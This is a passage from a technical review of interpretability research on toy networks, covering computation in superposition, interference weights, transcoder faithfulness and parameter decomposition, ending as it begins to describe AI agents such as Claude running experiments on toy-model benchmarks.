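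### Every pair of inputs at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how far such sharing could go in principle. Their task, Universal AND, has m inputs, each 0 or 1, with at most s equal to 1. The network has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) for inputs x_1 and x_2, so 100 inputs require 4,950 neurons.

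Their alternative uses random connections:

1. Connect each neuron to each input with a small probability p. Connections have weight 1, and all other weights are 0.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it stays silent unless at least two of its inputs are active.
3. To find the AND of inputs A and B, average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1, so that about 10 neurons are connected to both A and B. If only A and B are active, each of the 10 outputs 1, and the average is 1. If only A and C are active, the average should be 0. Each of the 10 neurons then fires only if it is also connected to C, which is true of about one in ten, so the average is about 0.1. If only C and D are active, the average is about 0.01. The same 1,000 neurons can compute whether both inputs in any other pair are active, as long as few inputs are active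 at once.

Some pairs will by chance share too few neurons for a reliable average. Hänni and colleagues set p = log² m / √d, where d is the number of neurons, so that each pair shares about log⁴ m neurons. They proved that, with this choice, a number of neurons that grows like log⁸ m / ε² keeps the error below a chosen limit ε for every allowed input. The proof assumes that s stays fixed as m grows.

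For very large m this is far less than one neuron per pair, but the result has little bearing on small networks. With natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, log⁸ m is about 200,000 at m = 100, where the obvious solution of one neuron per pair needs only 4,950 neurons.

Two extensions bring the construction closer to a real network. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width grows roughly as the square root of m. Small errors can grow over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that only clean up the features. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5 for nearly all inputs on which only a few of the circuit's values are 1 at any step.

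To make it more plausible that training could find such weights, Hänni and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with *random* weights and no biases, the AND of every pair can also be approximated by a weighted sum of the neurons. Training would then have approximate ANDs to build on from the start.

The same result is a reason for caution about linear probes. If a random layer already contains every AND, a probe can find a combination of features that the model never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes could read the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of features from language models, as Sam Marks observed. They also caution against assuming that a model uses every feature an SAE finds in it.

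They acknowledge that their theory covers only sparse, on-off features and assumes a particular definition of what it means for a layer to have computed something. They also allow that their perspective "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

### How much a layer can compute

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved that, for a broad class of tasks, the number of features a layer can compute grows much more slowly.

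Their lower bound comes from counting the parameter settings a network needs. Suppose a network can perform any reordering of 10 on-off features, depending on how its parameters are set. There are 10! = 3,628,800 reorderings, and each needs a different setting, so specifying the setting takes at least 22 bits. In general, reordering m′ features, or computing m′ chosen ANDs, takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits.

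A network with a fixed number of square layers of n neurons has on the order of n² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) to compute m′ features, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n² / log n features. The argument works for any activation function, even if the network gives wrong answers on some fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below one half. It assumes that the outputs come in a specified order, and the bounds are weaker otherwise.

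This is consistent with the much smaller number of neurons in Hänni and colleagues' construction. Universal AND is one fixed task, so the network doesn't need to be able to switch between tasks. Hänni and colleagues also don't count the weights that read off the answers, and each pair has its own set of these. Adler and Shavit require the outputs to fit into n dimensions again, so that another layer can use them.

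They also give a construction that nearly reaches their bound, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers. It makes no errors if at most two inputs are active, but the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

Adler and Shavit's main idea is to give each *output* a random set of neurons. To compute A AND B, the network sends both A and B to that output's neurons, and a bias of −1 keeps them inactive unless both inputs are true. Hänni and colleagues' construction instead gives each *input* a random set of neurons and uses that set for every pair that includes the input. Assigning neurons to outputs works better when each input contributes to only a few outputs, which Adler and Shavit think is the usual case in real networks. They use other methods for inputs that contribute to many outputs.

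Adler and Shavit report that, in a later study with Dan Alistarh, they found sets of this kind in small networks after ordinary training. That is better evidence than a proof of existence, although it too comes from toy networks.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred ReLUs

In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues built a simple model of "compressed computation" in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, mainly to test a method for splitting up a network's weights. The trained model appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons.

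Each input x is usually 0 and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix gives every input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, which resembles a residual stream. The neurons read from this space and write back to it, while a residual connection carries the original vector past them. The transpose of that matrix then produces 100 outputs, each of which should equal x + ReLU(x) for the corresponding input. Since the residual connection supplies x, the neurons apparently only have to supply ReLU(x).

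Without superposition, the best plan seems to be to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. The average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6 for an active input, so ignoring half the inputs gives a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per feature. The trained network had a lower loss.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly at right angles and typically overlap by about 0.03. When the network reads off one input, it also picks up a little of the other 99, and the neurons have to correct for that. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the model is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons with the target

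y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix of these small corrections. The designers had unintentionally mixed the inputs into the targets.

To find out whether the mixing mattered, Bhagat and colleagues trained the plain layer with different matrices. On sparse inputs, the layer no longer beat the loss of 0.0833 with M = 0, but it still did with a random M unrelated to an embedding. The loss fell as they made the entries of M larger, up to a typical size of about 0.03, and then rose.

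When a network trained with mixing continued training on clean targets, its loss went straight back to the naive level. This suggests that the mixing wasn't merely helping training find a good solution that would work without it.

A short calculation shows that the original result should have looked suspicious. For the 100 inputs in which exactly one feature is active, with value 1, the network's outputs form a 100 × 100 table that should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every output is a weighted sum of 50 neurons, so the table has rank at most 50. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, any such table has a total squared error of at least 50. Ignoring half the features gives an error of exactly 50, so no network with 50 neurons can do better than that on these inputs with clean targets, however it shares its neurons.

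This is essentially the 2022 result that linear networks gain nothing from superposition. The absolute-value network could benefit from superposition because its output ReLU removed interference, but the compressed-computation model has no ReLU at its output.

The calculation also suggests why mixing helped. With clean targets, all 100 features contribute equally, so 50 neurons can capture only half of the total. M makes some combinations of inputs contribute more than others, and the network can use its neurons for those. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that contribute most. They also constructed weights by hand from M alone. These beat the naive loss in a similar pattern, but by less than the trained weights did. They did not fully work out how the trained network functions.

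The model's design had many of the right parts, including known features, a clear measure and a result that could have turned out otherwise. It lacked a run with the residual connection's errors switched off. The researchers compared the loss with a baseline calculated for clean targets, although the targets were not clean.

### Raising the error to the fourth power

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim published a repaired version of the model in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had worked on both the original model and its refutation. They removed the residual connection so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), but with squared error the network still computed half of the ReLUs and ignored the others, as Bhagat and colleagues had found. When they changed the loss to the average fourth power of the error, the network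 learned all 100 features about equally well.

Their explanation is that the fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones. In the table from the last calculation, a network can either ignore 50 features, which leaves 50 errors of size 1, or pass on every feature at half strength, which leaves 100 errors of ½ and thousands of small leaks of about 0.05 into the outputs of other features.

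| Total error over the 100 inputs | Ignore half the features | Share the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 50 | 25 from weak outputs + 25 from leaks = 50 |
| Fourth power | 50 | 6.25 from weak outputs + less than 0.1 from leaks |

Under squared error, sharing neurons between features has no benefit, and when several features are active together, the shared neurons also mix them up. With the fourth power, the leaks add almost nothing to the loss, so the network can even amplify its outputs, though this increases the leaks. The trained network passes on active features at about 81% of their true strength.

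On this calculation, the two solutions tie at an exponent of 2, and any larger exponent should favour sharing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. In every case the error was spread almost evenly over the features. Its standard deviation across features was 3% to 5% of its mean, compared with 100% for squared error.

### What the repaired network learned

The input weights fall into two clearly separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to only 5, 6 or 7 of the 50 neurons, and the researchers call this set of neurons the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so the features are spread almost evenly across the neurons.

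When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword fire, and the output weights identify the feature from the pattern of active neurons. These weights are very close (cosine similarity 0.996) to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that doesn't have one.

To test whether the codeword identifies the feature, the researchers took the activations that one feature produces and placed them on the codeword neurons of another, for every pair of features with codewords of the same length. The largest output always belonged to the second feature, so the answer depends on the codeword rather than the exact activations. This is a fairly easy test to pass, though, because the large weights are all similar and moving activations between codewords changes little else.

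As a harder test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt the network from a short description. They kept the list of codewords and replaced all the weights with three numbers: one value for input weights inside a codeword, one for those outside, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. The table gives the loss of this network and several others, each divided by the loss of the trained network.

| Input weights | Output weights | Relative loss |
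|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 1.00 |
| Learned codewords, each weight fitted separately | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Learned codewords, two values | Fitted freely | 1.06 |
| Learned codewords, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords of 5 neurons with small overlaps | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Designed codewords of 5 neurons, overlaps not reduced | Pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Half the features computed, the rest ignored | – | about 28 |

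Three numbers and a list of codewords therefore explain most of what the network does. Designed codewords work just as well as the network's own, as long as they use every neuron equally often and no two overlap much.

The researchers don't fully understand the remaining 13%. The weights inside codewords vary, and making them equal increases the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But when they designed codewords in which all neurons have equal shares, the best weights still varied almost as much. The researchers also can't fully explain how the trained output weights differ from a pseudoinverse, and none of their designed networks matches the trained one.

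They also tested the design choice that had caused the earlier trouble. When they restored the random embedding but not the residual connection, the network learned the same solution. In a network ten times as large, the errors were again spread evenly, but they did not check that network for codewords.

The word "likely" in the paper's title is appropriate. The network approximates 100 ReLUs by sharing 50 neurons among them. But when one feature is active, it could not achieve a lower total squared error than a network that ignores half the features, so its success depends on a loss that penalizes large errors much more than small ones. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, not squared or fourth-power error, so whether their training rewards this kind of sharing is a separate question.

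Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) independently checked the effect of the loss in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They trained 400 small networks, many with twice as many on-off features as neurons, to report which features were active. They then calculated how many features could be active before some feature became impossible to detect reliably with any linear rule. With squared error, this happened at 2 active features or sooner. With the fourth power of the error, every feature remained reliably detectable with up to 4 active features in networks with 50 neurons, and up to 10 in networks with 400 neurons.

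Much of this came from having many random directions rather than from training. An untrained random network with 400 neurons managed up to 8. Trained networks were 42% better than random ones at 50 neurons but only 18% better at 400 on Borobia and colleagues' underlying measure, which is not limited to whole numbers. The largest networks may have needed more training, because all sizes got the same number of steps. The measure describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often detection fails on typical inputs.

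### Dense weights for the AND task

A year before the repair, Newgas (2025) had trained networks on Universal AND in *Compressed Computation* to see if they would find Hänni and colleagues' construction. He mostly used 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and exactly 3 active inputs, and gave the network a large set of output weights so that only the neurons were scarce. Because the AND of most pairs is 0 in any given example, he weighted the loss so that pairs with no, one and two active inputs counted equally as groups.

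The networks learned a different solution. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, as in the theory, but neither value was 0, so every neuron responded to every input. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others.

For any pair of inputs, this creates four kinds of neuron. Both weights can be positive (A), only the first (B1), only the second (B2), or neither (C). To get whole numbers, multiply the weights by 20, which makes them 2 and −5, and take a bias of 1. If no other inputs are active, the neurons respond as follows:

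| Kind of neuron | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| B1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A + C − B1 − B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Dividing the bottom row by 5 gives exactly the AND. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but there are hundreds of neurons of most kinds, and the output weights average over them to reduce the noise. Combining the same four kinds of neuron differently gives any other logical function of the two inputs, such as exclusive-or.

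Newgas argues that the dense solution is more accurate when few inputs are active because it averages over many more neurons. By his approximate calculation, the variance of its error is proportional to s²/d, while that of the sparse construction shrinks only like 1/√d. Hänni and colleagues chose sparse connections because they made the errors easier to bound in a proof, which is no advantage in training. Weight decay also favours many small weights over a few large ones. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for every pair of inputs to have its own, the network still learned the dense solution.

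With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the sparse construction's formula gives a p of about 0.67 using natural logarithms, so the construction would hardly be sparse. The clearest difference between the two is therefore the negative weights.

With 10 or more active inputs, training often found poor solutions, such as adding the two inputs instead of computing their AND. When the input weights were frozen at random values, training still produced output weights with a similar pattern. The two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. Newgas's result agrees with that of Borobia and colleagues in that random weights already account for much of the performance.

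The AND task leads to dense weights, while compressed computation leads to codewords of a few neurons. One likely reason is that inputs to the compressed-computation model can be negative. A neuron with a weight of −0.25 would fire on a negative input, when the correct output is 0. In the AND task, inputs are never negative, so negative weights can only silence a neuron. The two networks also differ in their losses and in the number of functions they compute, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most.

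Newgas reserves "computation in superposition" for networks whose inputs are already in superposition, and uses "compressed computation" when neurons are scarce. By these definitions, his own network and the simpler version of the repaired model perform compressed computation, because they receive each input separately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use a broader definition of computation in superposition, and their result with the random embedding suggests that the distinction makes little difference in their case.

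### A network that resembles a Bloom filter

A third trained network, in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026), also learned codewords. This one-layer network receives a mixture of a few tokens in varying amounts. It has to give equal probability to each of them and zero probability to every other token in a large vocabulary. The network has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

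A Bloom filter is a compact way to record which items are in a set. Each item has a few fixed positions in a row of switches, and adding the item turns those switches on. An item is judged to be in the set if all its switches are on. Suppose "cat" has positions 1, 4 and 7, and "dog" has 2, 4 and 9. Adding both turns on 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. A word with positions 1, 5 and 9 is correctly judged absent because switch 5 is off, but one with 1, 2 and 9 is wrongly judged present. The filter can therefore report an item that was never added, but it never misses one that was.

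The trained network gives each token a small set of neurons, much like the positions of a Bloom filter. Its hidden layer evens out the varying amounts, leaving mainly whether each neuron is on or off. Each token's score then depends on how many of its neurons are on. When the network makes a mistake, it usually does so as a Bloom filter would, by including one extra token whose neurons all happen to be on. It then splits the probability almost equally between that token and the correct ones.

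Gibson's network has to ignore the size of each input, whereas the repaired compressed-computation model has to reproduce it. The repaired model is always slightly wrong, while Gibson's is almost exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few. But both give each feature a short codeword, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that almost the same details remain unexplained in both. Gibson, for example, can explain why false positives are rare but not why the probabilities are so nearly equal.

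His training minimised the difference between two probability distributions, a loss closely related to the one used to train language models. This makes it less likely that codewords result from the fourth power alone.

Training doesn't always find the mechanism a researcher has in mind. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a network that must recognise valid pairs of first and last names. A handcrafted version recognises them by computing in superposition, but a trained version only partly uses the same mechanism.

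### The evidence from language models

None of this work shows computation in superposition in a language model. The most direct evidence concerns the error correction that Hänni and colleagues' deep networks need. If a model removes noise from its features between layers, small disturbances to its activations should have little effect on its output. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found this insensitivity in GPT-2 small in 2023. Hänni and colleagues call the finding only "weak evidence", and it could have other causes. For instance, a ReLU whose input is well below zero still outputs zero when that input changes slightly.

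Probes can't settle the question, because even random layers contain functions that nothing uses. Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. His result does change how surprising it is that a model with relatively few dimensions can give precise probabilities for a large vocabulary.

A convincing demonstration would have to identify a layer that computes more functions than it has neurons, then alter the shared neurons to check that the rest of the model relies on the results. This requires a trustworthy list of the layer's input and output features, which SAEs do not yet provide. As a more immediate step, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest training toy networks with several layers to see whether the sharing survives and whether anything like error correction appears.

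## Toy models of weights, 2025 to 2026: interference and parameter decomposition

Even a complete and correct list of a network's features would leave out how the network gets from one feature to the next. That depends on the weights. Let u be the direction of a feature in an earlier layer, v the direction that detects a feature in a later layer, and W the weight matrix between them. The first feature then affects the second with a strength of

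v · (W u),

which researchers call the virtual weight between the two features. If features never overlapped, a table of all the virtual weights would be a wiring diagram of the network. Features in superposition do overlap, so a virtual weight can be far from zero even when the network has no use for the connection. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Apollo Research turned to the weights themselves, and both groups started with toy models.

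### Interference weights

The storage network of 2022 computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats WᵀW as a table of virtual weights from every input feature to every output. Each output should copy its own input, so the ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

When five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, 20 of the 25 entries differ from this ideal. Ten are about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and ten are about −0.81, the cosine of 144 degrees. These are interference weights, which exist only because five directions can't all be at right angles in a plane. Someone who read the table literally would conclude that every feature strongly inhibits two others.

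The first model in the note has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature is active 2% of the time. At most 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights do anything useful. Olah and his co-authors consider two ways to define the rest:

1. Work out the weights that would be best if every feature had its own dimension. The difference between the actual weights and these ideal ones is interference.
2. Set one virtual weight to zero and measure the loss. If the loss rises, the weight was real. If it falls or stays the same, the weight was interference.

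Interference weights also differ between training runs. In two networks trained from different random seeds, the real weights were all clearly positive, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023 in the connections between SAE latents and output tokens in their one-layer language model. The resemblance suggests that language models have interference weights too, but the researchers stopped training the toy model early because this made it look more like the language model. In a fully trained version, the interference weights were more structured, though they still didn't agree perfectly between runs.

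In this first model, a researcher could separate real weights from interference weights by discarding the small ones. That would not have worked in the language model, where the two kinds overlapped in size, so Olah and colleagues built a second toy model. Its target is ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a random sparse matrix. The model has 128 features in 16 dimensions, and only about 200 of its 16,384 ideal weights are nonzero. Real and interference weights did overlap in this model, but settings that produced the overlap were hard to find, and it disappeared when the model was trained to convergence.

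### Separating them from the real weights

Both definitions take too much computation to apply to large models. Ten million features have 100 trillion virtual weights between them, and Anthropic's researchers already train replacement networks with tens of millions of features. The note therefore tests signs that a weight is real that take less computation to check, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. To judge these signs, it counts a weight as real if removing it raises the loss by more than 0.0001. The signs looked much more promising for finding the weights that matter most for the loss than for finding every real weight.

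Removing weights one at a time ignores how they act together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) addresses this by ranking all the virtual weights in the 128-feature toy model, keeping only the top k and measuring the loss for different values of k. Its learned ranking separated the weights better than other methods did. A network with some of its weights removed had a lower loss than the original, so at least in this toy model, some weights only increased the loss.

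Large models also show signs of interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares features' strongest weight connections with the connections that matter on a particular prompt, "The team completed all". Some of the strongest connections also mattered on the prompt. But for one feature in layer 20, the tokens with the strongest connections were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to what the feature does. On the prompt, the largest contribution came from the word "all". Interference would explain the unrelated tokens, but the comparison doesn't rule out other causes, such as a badly learned feature.

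Anthropic's earlier circuit analyses largely avoided the problem of interference weights by explaining one prompt at a time. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, so most of these weights have no effect there. An analysis of the whole network has to cover every input, so researchers need to know which connections are real. Olah and colleagues therefore suspect that the success of such an analysis may depend on whether researchers can ignore interference weights.

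Interference weights affect the network's outputs and may be one cause of adversarial examples. Olah and his co-authors still think researchers can probably ignore these weights when asking whether a model is aligned, because training doesn't favour them. They aren't fully convinced of this, and they ask readers to treat the whole note like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

### The right outputs from the wrong mechanism

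Another way to study computation is to replace an MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input using only a few latents at a time. Unlike an SAE, which only has to describe activations, a transcoder has to perform a computation, and that computation may differ from the MLP's.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input exactly, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single input p, which has ones in its first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a latent that fires on p and outputs all of p at once, although the original network has no such mechanism.

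The following simplified version has no negative inputs, so each output should equal its input. An honest copy of the network needs three active latents on p. A transcoder can manage with one:

- The first latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 on p, and adds the result to the first three outputs.
- The usual latent for x₁ becomes ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), which is 0 on p but still correct when only x₁ is active. The latents for x₂ and x₃ change in the same way.

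The transcoder's outputs are perfect on p and on inputs with one active feature. On the input (1, 1, 0), the original network outputs (1, 1, 0), but the transcoder outputs (½, ½, 0). If that input hardly ever occurs in training, this difference will barely affect the error on the training data.

Olah found that such latents depended on the product of how often p is repeated and how strongly the loss rewards sparsity. He largely removed them by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, each output depends only on its own input. The latent for p makes three outputs depend on all three inputs, so the transcoder's Jacobian differs from the network's even where their outputs agree. Comparing the Jacobians along random directions keeps the amount of compute low.

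The remedy is incomplete because the other latents stayed slightly distorted, and a transcoder could change its Jacobian by using latents that have large weights but are barely active. Superposition also adds interference to the Jacobian of a real MLP, so a transcoder that matched that Jacobian perfectly would also copy the interference.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure, also in a toy model with a known mechanism. A cross-layer transcoder's latents can each write to several later layers. The toy network computed a logical function in two steps, but the transcoder replaced them with direct connections from the inputs to the final answer. Training for sparsity encourages this, because an active latent can write to another layer with little extra penalty, whereas reproducing both steps requires another latent for the second.

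### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition avoids replacement networks by splitting up the weights the network already has. In the version from January 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each component P_c is a full set of weights for the network, most of them ideally zero. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* trains the components with three losses:

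- *Faithfulness* makes the components add up to the original weights, θ = Σ_c P_c.
- *Minimality* selects the k components with the most influence on the output for a given input, as estimated from gradients, and makes their sum produce the same output as the whole network.
- *Simplicity* penalises components that spread over many layers or have high rank, which means that they act on many independent directions.

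The natural decomposition of the superposition network has one component per feature. The component for feature i contains column i of W and zeros elsewhere, since the other columns have no effect when only feature i is active. With 5 features in 2 dimensions, APD found all 5 components, whereas an ordinary method such as singular value decomposition could find at most 2. The learned columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones but were about 11% too short. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the columns were about 6% too short.

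APD also found a component for each of the 100 inputs of the compressed-computation model, though less cleanly when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers. Some components also handled part of a second input. The method was sensitive to its settings, especially k, which a researcher wouldn't know for a real network. Each component took as much memory as the entire network, so APD was impractical for language models.

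### Stochastic parameter decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed both the components and the test of which ones matter. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ, each of which reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

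For each input, a small trained network predicts the importance g_c of each subcomponent, between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g_c and 1 and runs the original network with the altered weights. A subcomponent stays fully on if g_c is 1, and any amount of it should be removable without changing the output if g_c is 0. Training aims to make the altered network reproduce the original output, keep the importances as small as possible, and make the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

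Random removal is a stricter test than removing everything unimportant at once. If one subcomponent adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing either alone does. Random masks sometimes remove only one of the two, so both have to count as important. The same reasoning suggests that parameter decomposition should avoid invented latents like the one for p. Because the parts must add up to the original weights, something else would have to cancel the invented part, and random masks would reveal the pair by removing one without the other.

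On the superposition network, the cosine similarities rose to 1.000 and the lengths were within about 1% of the true ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a harder toy model, with an identity matrix inserted between the two steps of the superposition network. With 5 features and 2 dimensions, the correct answer is 5 subcomponents for the features and 2 for the identity matrix, which every input uses. The stochastic method found exactly these, while APD failed. It also handled a three-layer version of compressed computation, though the results for the multi-layer models varied with the random seed.

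Other ways of splitting up weights appeared at about the same time. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which looks for directions that reconstruct the network's gradients on individual inputs rather than its weights.

### From toy models to language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method keeps the random masks but also searches for the masks that do the most damage. It uses five losses: one for the random masks, one for the adversarial masks, one that encourages small importances, one that encourages small leftover weights, and one that penalises subcomponents for being important on many inputs.

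The last of these deals with a weakness of rank-one parts. If two separate mechanisms write to the same direction u, their sum is

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ,

which is also rank one. One subcomponent can then do both jobs. The problem is clearest in a toy model called ping-pong superposition, where 64 small circuits share layers of 21 neurons and only one circuit is active at a time. In groups of eight, the circuits start or end at the same neurons, so a decomposition that rewards only small importances has no reason to separate the eight matrices into 64. The researchers also saw signs of merged mechanisms in some of their language-model decompositions.

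The method found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 important at each position in a text. Many have clear roles. In the second attention layer, for example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The previous-token head described in 2021 may therefore be too small a unit in some models.

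The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column compares the decomposed model's loss with the original model's earlier in training, so 27% means it predicts as well as the original did after 27% of its training.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
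| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversarial test went less well. It alters only subcomponents that the method has marked as unimportant, so ideally the output would stay almost the same. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps or more.

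A test that needed no ground truth was more encouraging. When the researchers gave the method between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting only those active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, no matter how many they were given. This suggests the number of subcomponents used depends more on the network than on the researchers' settings. The method also needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

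The adversarial method found interpretable parts in a small model, but it is unclear whether it works on larger ones. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one matrix in Gemma-2-2B. A language model had to pick out the one example in five that didn't belong to a component. The adversarial method scored 0.20, which is chance, while their own method scored 0.62. The adversarial method's result is poor but not conclusive, because the comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method and covers one matrix rather than a whole model.

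Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone allow many decompositions, so their method ties each part to a feature in the activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output directly. It doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights or test them by removing some at random, because they found that adding losses for these had mixed or negative effects. But without those losses, the objective doesn't rule out the unfaithfulness that Olah demonstrated.

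### When the inventors choose the answer

Recovery scores close to 1 in the superposition network show that the optimisation works, which is not trivial given how sensitive APD was, but they don't show that the objective identifies mechanisms in a network whose mechanisms are unknown. Each column of W matters only when its own input is active, so an objective that favours parts that add up to W, with as few as possible in use on each input, almost specifies the columns in advance.

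Even in the toy models, researchers didn't always know the right answer. APD split the output matrix of the compressed-computation model into about 100 components, one per input, and its inventors reported this as a success. The stochastic method found a single block of rank 50 instead. Its inventors, all three of whom had also worked on APD, concluded that the earlier result was wrong because of a badly chosen k, and admitted that they had originally been unsure what the right answer was. The stochastic method finds the block only when its importance penalty is in a middle range. If the penalty is too strong, it also splits the matrix into roughly one part per input. In a language model, researchers would have no agreed answer to show which setting is right.

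Bhagat and colleagues showed that the same toy model had a deeper flaw, in that its low loss came from an accidental mixing of inputs into the targets. Both methods had produced about 100 neat parts for the input matrix, as the designers expected, and the mixing was not obvious from them.

The toy models and the methods may also share a mistaken assumption, that mechanisms add up. Parameter decomposition requires this, but Olah and colleagues doubt that it always holds. In their example, a network has to double two features represented in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give a weight of 4. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism, but this is less natural when features share their weights only partly, as in the 128-feature toy model.

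The harder toy models are better evidence, because a method could fail on them. APD failed on the hidden identity matrix, and the ping-pong construction exposes a weakness in rank-one parts that the easier models would not have revealed. But the methods' developers chose these tests too. A fairer test would use a toy model built by someone else, with the method's settings fixed before anyone compares its output with the answer.

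According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition can separate real connections from interference when the interference is known. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* already provides a suitable network for this test.

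## AI agents working on toy models they were given, 2024 to 2026

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that plans, runs and reports experiments over many steps. A toy model with a known answer is a convenient task for such an agent because the network trains in minutes and a program can score the result. Researchers have given agents several of these tasks, and the researchers usually chose both the network and the scoring measure.

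The idea of giving AI agents toy models to study goes back at least to FIND, a 2023 benchmark in which a language model had to describe what a hidden function does. In 2024, Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, which produced whole papers starting from human-written code templates. One template trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks that show grokking. The system proposed variations, such as different initial weights, and wrote up the results. People had already discovered grokking and decided how to measure it.

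### Claude on SynthSAEBench

In March 2026, Chanin asked an agent to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench. The best SAE in the original study had reached an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes. Chanin had not thought an SAE could match the probes.

Chanin wrote the task into a text file and ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop on a server, each time telling it to follow the file. In every round, Claude chose an idea, programmed it, trained an SAE and wrote a report. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. While Claude worked, he occasionally edited a list of ideas in the file.

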